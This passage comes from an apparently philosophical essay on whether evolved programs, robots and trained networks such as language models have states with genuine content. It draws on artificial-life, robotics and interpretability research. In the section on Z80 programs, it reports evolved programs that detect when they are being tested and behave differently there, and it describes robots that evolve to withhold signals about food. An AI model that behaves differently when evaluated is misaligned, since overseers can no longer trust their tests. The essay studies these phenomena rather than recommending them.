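2. It ran the joined program from the first byte, for a limited number of steps. The instructions could move two pointers along the 128 bytes, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a loop.
3. It cut the result in half and put both halves back among the other programs.

Mutations also occasionally changed a byte. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying. Even so, self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. One of them was a short loop that copied a byte, moved both pointers and repeated. It wrote its copy backwards, but the copy was still identical because the program read the same in both directions.

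The copiers were rarely there from the start. After 128 epochs, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. A handwritten copier added at the start took over within the same period in 22% of runs. If random copiers spread about as well as the handwritten one, only a percent or two of the runs can have begun with a copier. Copiers also took over in about half the runs without mutation, so mutation was not essential. Most copiers therefore seem to have arisen because programs kept rewriting one another.

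Whether copiers appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself into the other program, copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copier ever appeared. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. In a variant of SUBLEQ they wrote one of 25 bytes, but no copier appeared by itself there either. Handwritten copiers spread readily in both versions of SUBLEQ, so the difficulty was getting the first one.

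Before the first copier appeared, there was no selection, so programs had nothing to succeed or fail at. Afterwards, the copying loop had a proper function in Neander's sense, because earlier loops of that type had spread by copying. But a loop that copies regardless of circumstances is not about anything. A program would need a state that it used to select among actions in order to have content.

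### Copiers that also solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave such programs problems to solve. They began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, to be run on the Z80, a simple microprocessor that has no instruction for multiplying. They divided the programs into 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. A program's partner was usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it could come from any niche.

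Before each interaction, the computer tested the program alone. It put a number from 0 to 15 into register D, one of the processor's small storage slots, ran the program, and read the answer from register E. A program that was right for three different inputs then interacted with probability 1, minus a deduction for the time it had taken. Any other program interacted with probability 0.3. Passing the test did not copy a program, so one that could calculate *n*² but not copy itself would only interact more often until another program overwrote it.

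In runs of a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve their niche's problem. The first successful copiers could not do both, because their copying code filled the whole program. For every two bytes they copied, they needed one instruction to load the bytes and another to push them into the partner's memory. As these "Load–Push" copiers spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, and the number of solved problems fell. The number rose again when copiers based on the LDIR instruction took over. It copies a whole block of memory by itself, which left most of the program free for arithmetic.

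| Copier | How it copies | Bytes needed in the simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| Load–Push | Two bytes at a time, with no loop | 32 |
| LDD | One byte at a time, in a loop | 11 |
| LDIR | The whole program with one instruction | 4 |

Compact copiers had an advantage even without problems to solve, because a random mutation was less likely to damage them. When the researchers removed the tests, LDIR still replaced Load–Push, but more slowly. Removing the tests also let every program interact at the full rate, which should have made evolution faster if anything, so the slowdown is good evidence that the tests sped up the change. When the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions, copiers based on the clumsier LDD took over. Without the tests, that takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

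Occasional contact between niches was also important, because it let programs that had solved an easy problem spread into a niche with a harder one and build on their solution. Programs in niches with no contact solved nothing harder than linear problems such as 2*n*. When all 524,288 programs worked on one problem at a time, they solved at most 15 of the 32 problems, all among the simplest.

Fewer runs solved the arithmetic problems when the programs had to evolve their own means of copying. When the researchers supplied perfect copying, over 96% of runs on average solved each quadratic problem, compared with roughly 50 to 60% when copying had to evolve. For cubic problems, the figures were 21 to 31% with supplied copying and 4 to 7% when it had to evolve.

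### Programs that behave differently when tested

The deduction for running time was *C* × *k*/512, where *k* is the average number of steps a program took in its tests and *C* is the severity of the penalty. Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight values of *C*, from 0 to 0.7. As *C* rose, programs took fewer steps, mainly because they evolved to halt once they had the answer.

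In a minority of simulations, programs also came to behave differently in tests and in interactions. They could do this because register D always starts at 0 in an interaction, but in a test it holds the input, which is 0 only one time in sixteen. Some programs halted only if D was not 0, while others copied themselves only if D was 0. Copying takes 32 to 46 steps and is useless in a test, because there is no partner and the computer discards the copy. With *C* at 0.3, skipping 46 steps raises a program's chance of interacting by 0.3 × 46/512, or about 2.7 percentage points.

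One program that calculates *n*² does this in a remarkably economical way:

1. It adds D to another register, in such a way that the result is 0 only if D is 0. If the result is 0, the processor sets a single bit called the zero flag.
2. If the flag is set, the program jumps back to bytes it has already passed, but starts reading them one byte later than before. Read from there, they are an instruction to copy the program.
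3. If the flag is not set, the program goes on to calculate *n*². The first time through, the processor had read the copying instruction as part of an address, so it copied nothing.

Papineau's analysis of the eagle call fits the zero flag quite well. The addition is the producer and the jump is the consumer, which responds to the flag by starting to copy. Copying was useful in the past when there was a partner to overwrite, and otherwise it wasted time. So the flag means that there is a partner, and it is false when a test uses 0 as an input. Each test uses three of the sixteen possible inputs, so this should happen in about 19% of tests. In those tests, every instruction works correctly, yet the program copies itself into memory that the computer is about to discard. Bacteria make a similar mistake when warmth leads them to prepare for an oxygen shortage that never comes.

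Neander could reply that the program can detect only whether D is 0, so the flag means only that D is 0 and is not false. One could also doubt that selection favoured the jump because it saved time in tests. Halting only in tests became more common as the penalty increased, which suggests that saving time mattered, but the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect). A more direct experiment would start D at a random number in interactions too and check whether later generations lost the jump, as bacteria lost their early responses once the cue stopped predicting anything.

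If selection did favour the jump for this reason, then on the selection-based account the flag would have a content that can be false and that nobody specified. Cicala and colleagues wanted quick, correct arithmetic, and did not ask for programs that could tell a test from an interaction. This would make the flag a better candidate for spontaneous intentionality than Pask's ear or the evolved radio, because Pask had chosen what his threads should detect and Layzell's circuits had no state that could be false.

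### Robots that signal and conceal

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, studied signals between individuals. They evolved 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations in a simulation, then successfully transferred the results to real robots. The arena contained a food source and a poison source, which both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, it gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see. Its genome set the strengths of 30 connections in a simple neural network, and the first generation's genomes were random.

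A robot that helped others find the food could be crowded out, because only eight of the ten robots could fit around it. The researchers therefore compared colonies of identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones, and selection of the best colonies with selection of the best individuals. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times.

When colonies of identical robots competed against each other, signals evolved in all 20 repeats. In 12 repeats, robots tended to light up near the food, and others approached blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of these the others avoided blue light. Food signallers scored about 260 points on average and poison signallers about 197, but no population changed its code in the last 200 generations. As in Lewis's signalling game, changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined the code.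 *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that this also makes it hard for communication to start, because a new signal is useless until others respond to it.

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they emitted blue light away from the food. Other robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 repeats, and colonies did worse than with the lights disabled.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated how this could come about. They first made robots flash blue light at random. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, which concentrated the light there. After nine generations, others were moving towards the light. In a second experiment, the flashing could evolve too. The researchers measured how well the direction of blue light predicted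 the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply as selection favoured robots that stayed dark near food.

Some robots kept lighting up near food. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

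These robots are too simple to intend to deceive, but their signals may still be false. If selection favoured approaching blue light because food was usually near it, then on Papineau's analysis the state that makes a robot approach means that there is food in that direction. That state is false when the light is far from the food. A robot that stays dark only withholds information, as the sexton would have done by hanging no lantern. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, the light might have no meaning, because unrelated robots competing for a crowded food source may never benefit from the same outcome.

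### Digital organisms that learn

Neither the robots nor the Z80 programs could learn an association during their lives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) used Avida, a system in which programs reproduce, mutate and compete for 3,600 places. The first programs could only reproduce. Each program started at the beginning of a winding trail of nutrients. Its score was the number of nutrients it reached, minus the number of empty squares it stepped on, divided by the length of the trail. A higher score made its offspring run faster and so reproduce sooner.

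One number along the trail marked a left turn and another a right turn, but the computer chose new numbers for each organism, so organisms could not inherit the correct response to a number. Many populations evolved a strategy that did not require learning. At every turn, their organisms tried the same direction first, and if that led to an empty square, they stepped back and turned the other way. These organisms scored about 80%, while those that learned which number meant which turn scored 97 to 99%.

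Evolution produced neither strategy unless the trails began in a predictable way:

| Start of the trail | Runs (out of 50) in which organisms finished it | Of these, runs in which they learned |
|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 13 | 5 |
| Number of straight squares predicts the first turns | 23 | 3 |
| Unpredictable | 0 | 0 |

No organism got past the first turn on the unpredictable trails. Pontes and colleagues conclude that learning had to build on simpler abilities, such as sensing the trail and stepping back onto it, and that these abilities evolved only where part of the trail stayed the same between generations. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by making the organism store the current number after a wrong turn. Its ancestors already had the instructions for storing a number but had gained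 nothing from them.

In a second experiment, the two turn numbers swapped meanings about 85% of the way along. Only 18 of 900 runs produced organisms that could relearn them, and in 10 of those runs the organisms could handle any number of swaps. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) chose associative learning to study how earlier mutations prepare the way for later ones, and they call the trait rare yet evolvable in such systems.

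The swap is a good test of misrepresentation. Suppose an organism has learned that 37 marks a right turn. After the swap, 37 marks a left turn, but the organism still turns right and steps onto an empty square because its stored association is now false. An organism that can relearn then changes the association, so the mistake affects what it does next, unlike the zero flag's mistakes. Natural selection produced the ability to learn but could not have produced this particular content, since the computer picked the numbers when the organism was born. That fits Dretske's view that learning can give an artifact's states a meaning that its makers did not assign.

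### Whether the designers supplied the meaning

In computer and robot evolution experiments, people wrote the programming languages, built the sensors and decided what earned points. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, argues that evolutionary robotics models animal breeding rather than natural selection, and calls it "robot husbandry". He adds that researchers have to design the first generation by hand, including its sensors and motors.

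Breeding does not take away an animal's own intentionality. A sheepdog sees sheep, even though shepherds chose its ancestors for herding. But dogs had minds before anyone bred them, so the example does not show that artificial selection can create intentionality. A better reply is that Papineau's four steps depend on what a response achieved that led selection to favour it, not on whether someone arranged the selection. *Computational Life* had no reward at all, and *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a robot simulation with no scoring formula, in which two robots reproduce if they come close together and a random robot dies at each birth.

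The objection is stronger against some results than others. Floreano and colleagues decided that sitting on grey paper was good and sitting on black paper was bad. If the robots' signals mean "food" only because of that decision, one could call their content derived. Nobody made a similar decision about the zero flag, although the researchers did impose the penalty that made it useful. All these results arose in systems that people had designed, and they are spontaneous only in the sense that nobody specified the results themselves. They are not evidence that a computer or its instructions could arise by themselves, and SUBLEQ shows how much can depend on the instructions.

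### Whether simulated stakes are real

Another objection is that nothing in these experiments matters to the programs. A robot at the food source gains points but no energy, and a robot that fails to find it does not starve. An Avida organism cannot detect its own score. On this view, simulated hunger is not real hunger, so nothing that evolved to satisfy it can have real goals or make real mistakes.

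Pontes and colleagues reply to part of this. They say that their organisms' surroundings are simulated but the evolution is real, because programs pass on their instructions with errors and some leave more copies than others. This reply is even stronger for the self-copying programs, which have no simulated food or arena. When one overwrites another, a physical pattern in the computer's memory disappears and a copy of a different pattern replaces it. Van Hateren's claim that nothing in a computer physically reproduces therefore seems hasty.

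Real copying is enough for a theory on which content depends only on selection, but not for Jonas or Bickhard, who think meaning comes from a system's need to keep itself going. A stored program does nothing to preserve itself between rounds, because the computer keeps its bytes in place. The program's behavior affects whether its lineage continues but has little effect on whether the program itself continues to exist, since a power failure would erase every program, however well it copies.

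The objection is also right about hunger itself. Pontes and colleagues say that their organisms evolved an "intrinsic value system", because the organisms came to avoid empty squares and to link them with the number that had led there. This behavior gives no reason to think that an empty square feels bad to them.

### Whether the states are about anything outside the computer

Even if these states have content, perhaps they are only about bytes. The zero flag's "partner" is another 32 bytes of memory, and the nutrients in Avida are numbers in a table that an outside observer calls food.

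But a state about bytes is still about something. Computer memory is part of the physical world, and the partner's bytes are as distinct from the flag as an eagle is from an alarm call. Searle would object that nothing is a byte unless someone interprets it as one, but the jump depends on voltages, which would have the same effects whatever anyone called them. The content is limited, though. An Avida organism's stored number might mean "turning right leads to a square that speeds up reproduction", but it has no connection with anything edible.

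When a network evolved in simulation is put into a real robot, it has been selected only for finding simulated food. On a strict selection-based theory, it is therefore unclear whether the robot's first approach to a real blue light involves a state about real food. Dennett's coin detector was in a similar position when it arrived in Panama. He would say that the robot's states are about the real arena if the researchers chose the network for its ability to work there. That content would depend on their choice, but further selection among real robots could give the network its own history with real lights.

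### What repeated runs can show

Winfield quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote in 1992 that scientists had been able to study only one evolving system and could not wait for interstellar flight to give them another. Computer experiments provide more systems and let researchers change one condition at a time. They can show that a set of conditions is sufficient for a result, and roughly how often those conditions produce it.

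The runs in which Cicala and colleagues removed the LDIR instruction show that their results did not depend on that one convenient instruction. Failures are harder to interpret. Learning evolved in none of the 50 runs on unpredictable trails, but it was rare everywhere. Even if the true rate were 2%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases in 50 runs. The stronger evidence that these trails prevented learning is that the organisms never got past the first turn, where they would have begun to learn.

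Self-copying programs arose in 40% of runs in one language, nearly all runs in another and none in a third, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how often chemistry produces life. The experiments can show that a proposed evolutionary path works, but not which path evolution took on Earth. A closed simulation also cannot produce a sense for something its programmer left out.

Winfield's list of the limits of such experiments includes their bare surroundings and how little evolution they contain, since populations are small and generations are few. In one experiment he discusses, researchers evolved the stiffness of a swimming robot's tail to study how fish acquired backbones. He points out that because they had built the tail themselves, they could model the evolution of a better backbone but not of the first one.

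## What is found inside trained AI systems

Engineers make most AI systems by training rather than by simulated evolution. Training changes a single system a little at a time, often on an enormous scale. Researchers can record every number inside such a system while it runs, change some of them and run it again. This lets them look for internal states that nobody specified and test whether those states affect what the system does.

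### How training resembles natural selection

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many simple steps. Adjustable numbers called weights control how strongly each step affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, a formula measures the network's error, called the loss, and a method called gradient descent changes the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the loss is (6 − 2*w*)². With *w* at 1, the network answers 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number and subtracts the result from *w*. If that number is 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. After more steps like this, *w* settles close to 3.

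Natural selection would reach 3 less directly, by repeatedly copying the better networks in a population, with random errors in the copies. The crucial difference, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a preprint by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, is that mutations are random, while training moves weights towards a lower loss. Training also involves no reproduction, and people choose what to score.

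These differences matter less than they may seem to if content depends on selection. Papineau's analysis requires that a response persisted because of what it achieved, not that it first appeared at random. Reproduction may also be unnecessary, if Garson is right about how parts acquire functions. Gradient descent fits these accounts imperfectly, because it adjusts all the weights together and seldom removes anything completely. But it tends to strengthen patterns of activity that lower the loss and weaken those that raise it.

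The choice of score matters more because it determines which outputs count as good, though not how the network produces them. A pattern inside the network may also survive as a by-product, like the thumping of a heart, so researchers have to show that it does something useful.

### Reading and changing internal states

The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its activations. To find out what information they carry, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations alone. A linear probe has a list of numbers, **w**<sub>*k*</sub>, for each possible answer *k*. It scores each answer by multiplying every activation by the matching number in that answer's list and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score.

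A probe could succeed by computing the fact itself rather than reading it from the network. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with one given only the network's original input. Even with these precautions, the network might not use the information the probe finds.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds by changing the network's activations. If **g** is the list of activations, they can replace it with **g** + **w**<sub>*k*</sub>, which pushes the network towards the state that the probe reads as answer *k*. If the network then behaves as though *k* were the case, and random changes of the same size have less effect, the network probably uses that information.

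### A puzzle-playing agent that forms plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The network learned over 250 million moves by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for what its actions achieve. Its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves, but they gave it three layers of memory laid out like the board, each holding 32 numbers per square, and three rounds of computation before every move.

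The researchers guessed that the network might represent, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never, so a probe for one square needed only 32 × 5 = 160 numbers. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its predictions for each square in the matching part of its memory.

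When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some games, the network laid out a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before starting, the probes became better at predicting what it would later do, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

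To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels that offered a short way and a long way. In half of them, the choice was between routes for the player, and in the other half between routes for a box. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The researchers added the "never" list to squares along the short way, and the list for a suitable direction to the square where the long way began. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long way:

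| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe's lists | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, using random lists | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's lists | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random lists | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random lists varied widely, so just disturbing the network can sometimes be enough to stop it from taking the short way. The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random changes there almost never worked.

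These states have a fairly strong claim to content. Later computation uses them to choose moves, and they seem to have developed because they helped solve puzzles. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra waiting time only once the probes could read its plans well. A plan has the same direction of fit as the customer's shopping list, since it is satisfied if the box goes where the plan sends it. The network also seems to get facts wrong. When it plans a route that a box cannot follow, it treats the route as possible, and it can correct this mistake before moving. However, the evidence for such corrections comes from particular examples, and the researchers leave open whether more general kinds of network would learn to plan in other environments.

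### World models in language models

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to "mat" and to every other possible continuation. Making these predictions does not obviously require information about cats or mats.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, takes its main evidence, in the version published in 2026, from a 2023 experiment. Li and colleagues trained a network of this type on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The network received lists such as "F5 D6 C3" without the rules or a description of the board. It learned to make mostly legal moves, although there are far too many positions to memorise. By applying probes to its activations, the researchers could determine whether each square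 was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 post by Coelho Mollo and Millière on their paper of that name, research on networks trained on board games also indicates that these internal representations of the board affect the networks' moves.

Ordinary text can teach a model about relations in the world too. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 the names and numerical computer codes of some colours, then asked for the codes of other colours, and it did well. It could also learn directions on small text grids and apply them after the researchers rotated the grids, so it was less likely to be repeating phrases from its training. The researchers studied the model's answers, so their results give less direct evidence about its internal states than the Othello probes do.

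### Good prediction without the underlying model

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can predict extremely well without learning what a scientist would consider the underlying facts. The paper compares this to the difference between Kepler, who could predict the paths of planets, and Newton, whose laws explained those paths and also applied to other problems.

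They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems it scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. If it had worked from the planets' masses, distances and velocities, it should have found it easy to learn the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*².

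The researchers trained the network further on examples of these forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search did not cause the failure.

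They also devised a more general test and applied it to Othello. They trained networks on many small, invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the position of the board, then tested them on new cases. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer whenever two lists of moves lead to the same position, and should often give different answers when they lead to different positions. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second after training on Othello games. Without that training, it scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the other four types of network tested, training on games raised the first score and lowered the second.

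The networks seem to have learned mainly which moves are legal, rather than the full board position. When trained to output whole positions, one network often got the position wrong but the set of legal next moves exactly right. Different positions can allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such positions alike.

This does not contradict the earlier probe results. A probe shows that the position can be recovered from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the position when it learns something new. They point out that if several facts can be read from the activations, a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

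The results are evidence against these networks having thoughts about gravity, but not against their states representing something. If, as Papineau holds, a state means whatever condition made it useful, a network rewarded only for predicting moves may well have states about which moves are legal rather than about the whole board. The theorem that competent agents must contain world models does not apply to the orbit network, because it was trained only to predict the next position. Much larger language models, trained on almost every subject, may have learned more general facts.

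Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a trained system's content may be partly or wholly "alien", dividing the world in ways people do not. Vafa and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the strange force laws, which might look like alien content. They say the network applies separate rules of thumb to different tasks.

### Words, the world or human beliefs

Philosophers disagree more sharply about ordinary language models, because everything these models learn about the world comes through people. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through preference tuning. People compare its answers, typically under company instructions to favour those that are helpful, harmless and accurate. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

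Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can have content about the world if they meet two conditions. A state must carry information about something, and training must have selected it because carrying that information helped. They think text meets the first condition because its writers lived in the world and their words reflect it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with quarks or ancient cities. Tuning for accuracy meets the second condition, since whether an answer is accurate depends on the facts. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough by itself in limited domains such as board games, where keeping track of the position helps a model predict the next move.

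*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, for this kind of argument to work, a model would need functions directed at particular things in the world and representations of those things that help it fulfil those functions.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, denies that training supplies such functions. It concludes that before tuning, a model's states represent how often words occur together, and that tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in the texts and ratings they provide.

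This is a serious objection. Suppose, for example, that the people rating a model's answers all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will reward "Sydney" and penalise "Canberra", so the model will learn to say "Sydney". The ratings change the weights, so the truth makes a difference only if it affects the ratings.

This resembles the dispute over which step in the process of catching a fly a frog's signal is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are only a step between the facts and the ratings, much as light is a step between the fly and the frog's eye. The reply is fair when raters check their facts, because the tuning then depends mostly on what is true. It is weaker when raters share a mistake, because a model that repeats the mistake still gets good ratings, whereas a frog that keeps catching things with no food in them will starve.

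Researchers could test this by tuning copies of one model on ratings from people with different false beliefs, then probing each copy for a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. If that state tracked the raters' mistakes, the result would support the ICML paper's view. If it still tracked the truth while the model's answers matched the raters' beliefs, the model would seem to distinguish what is true from what people want to hear.

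The objection applies less to some kinds of training than to others. When a model writes a program and a computer scores it by running it, the score depends on whether the program works, whatever anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention recent robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links what they see, what they do and whether they succeed. Some of a robot's states may persist because they help it act successfully on real objects.

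### Whether the connection to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but says that it selects for the wrong thing. A frog needs its eyes to find food, so its states are selected by how well they work in the world. A language model needs only to produce suitable language, and its connection with the world is derived from that of its raters.

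He also distinguishes a past causal link to the world from a current one. Real fires led people to write about fire, and their writing shaped the model, but no fire now affects the model's states the way a passing fly affects a frog's. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because there is no air to breathe there. The model may keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

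*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees that a model stays connected with the facts, because people can alter the training texts and ratings as they like. Ruyant suggests in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a model directly represents a class of appropriate language that its makers have constructed, rather than the world.

The Mars example may show less than Cojocariu intends. Someone on Earth who had not heard about conditions on Mars could give the same bad advice, and we would say that they had a false belief about Mars. We would expect a state with content to go wrong when the world changes. A model that could read the settlers' sensors would also respond to current conditions without further training. But Cojocariu is right that text-trained models differ from people in an important way. A person who learns about quarks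 from books has also learned about tables by bumping into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a text-trained model's complete dependence on others sets it apart from living things.

Content borrowed from people may still be intrinsic, unlike a map's meaning, which is derived from people's interpretation of it. A child learns from others what "uranium" means, but her thoughts about uranium do not need anyone to interpret them. A language model's states could similarly have content that is intrinsic but not original.

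### Content that depends on present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to identify a system's function by what people design, deploy or use it for, ignoring its training history. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it originally learned to predict text. Each part of the chatbot has the function of doing whatever helps it answer them. If a state helps by carrying information about some fact, it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

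The paper argues that a part can have such a function even if nobody knows about the part. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would last, so on this account the minerals' function was to form those structures. The paper adds that researchers who look inside AI systems usually want to know how the parts contribute to what people use the systems for now.

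On this theory, content depends heavily on people's purposes. If a company began to sell an unchanged model for a different purpose, some of the model's states might change their content, just as Dennett's coin detector changed its function in Panama. The theory also has trouble with states that help a model do something nobody wants, and researchers have good reason to look for such states. Users' purposes set no standard for these states to meet, even though training history can explain why they exist. And if content depends on people's purposes in this way, it is derived, even if nobody planned the state itself.

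### Whether the outputs mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) is mainly about the words that models produce rather than their internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, what she said depends on what she intended.

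They extend this to all words. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and different communities use them differently. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, so a speaker's intention has to determine which version of English they are speaking. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs are strictly meaningless, although people can still learn true things from them.

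One reply is that a model can defer to other speakers, as people do when they use the name "Aristotle" without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita could repeat a sentence about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the original speaker meant. The meaning of the repeated sentence would then depend on that speaker's intention. But a model that has learned from millions of writers may have no particular speaker to defer to when it produces a new sentence.

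A better reply is that transformers compute different activations for the same word in different contexts, so "bat" produces one state in a story about caves and another in a report of a cricket match. If those states have content, they could determine which kind of bat the output is about, even if they are much simpler than a human intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, so its states can distinguish only two patterns of use. Their conclusion about outputs therefore depends on what, if anything, the internal states represent. That conclusion does not apply to the Sokoban network, which produces no language.

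### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A state can have content without being a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having content does not imply having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world. They consider five conditions from different theories: internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from some kind of selection. They think the evidence suggests that language models meet all five. But they argue that beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable tendencies to act, so it matters whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may be, but they do not consider this evidence decisive.

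*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a reason to expect something like belief in these models. Tracking the truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent whether sentences are true, much as it may represent colours and directions. A sceptic can object that a model trained to predict text must also predict the false sentences people write. But tracking the truth might help with that too, for example in predicting how a character in a story will react to a lie.

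A model's activations differ from sentence to sentence, and experiments can establish which of these differences affect its answers and when an internal state appeared in training. They cannot settle whether a state gets its content from training, present use or consciousness. Someone who agrees with Searle or Seth that minds need particular biological properties could accept every result from probes and interventions and still deny that the network thinks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

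### How spontaneous such content would be

The Othello positions and Sokoban plans in the networks are spontaneous in the sense that nobody wrote them in. Chance alone could not realistically have produced them. Even if each of 109 million weights had only two possible values, the odds against getting one particular combination at random would be about 10<sup>32,800,000</sup> to 1. A network that matched a trained one by accident would be a software version of Swampman, the imaginary duplicate of a person formed by chance.

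Language models are poor evidence that intentionality can arise where there was none before. The texts they learn from are already about things, and so are the judgments of the people who rate their outputs. If a model's states are about the world, that is more like a child learning from her parents than like the first animals acquiring minds, because those animals had no earlier minds to learn from. Some of the content might still be new, since a model could find patterns in the texts that none of the writers had noticed.

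The Sokoban network is a better comparison because it learned from the results of its own moves, without examples of plans or descriptions of the game in words. People did supply the puzzles and the goal, by rewarding the network for putting boxes on targets. They also gave it a memory laid out like the board, which probably made plans easier to form. Dretske's account of learned meaning seems to fit this network fairly well, though the network's plans concern only simulated squares and boxes.

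A robot that learned only by acting on real objects would avoid that limitation. Gemini Robotics and similar systems come closer to this than a chatbot does, but they are also trained on language and descriptions of tasks. It would therefore be hard to tell which of their states got their content from the robots' own successes and which got it from people's words.
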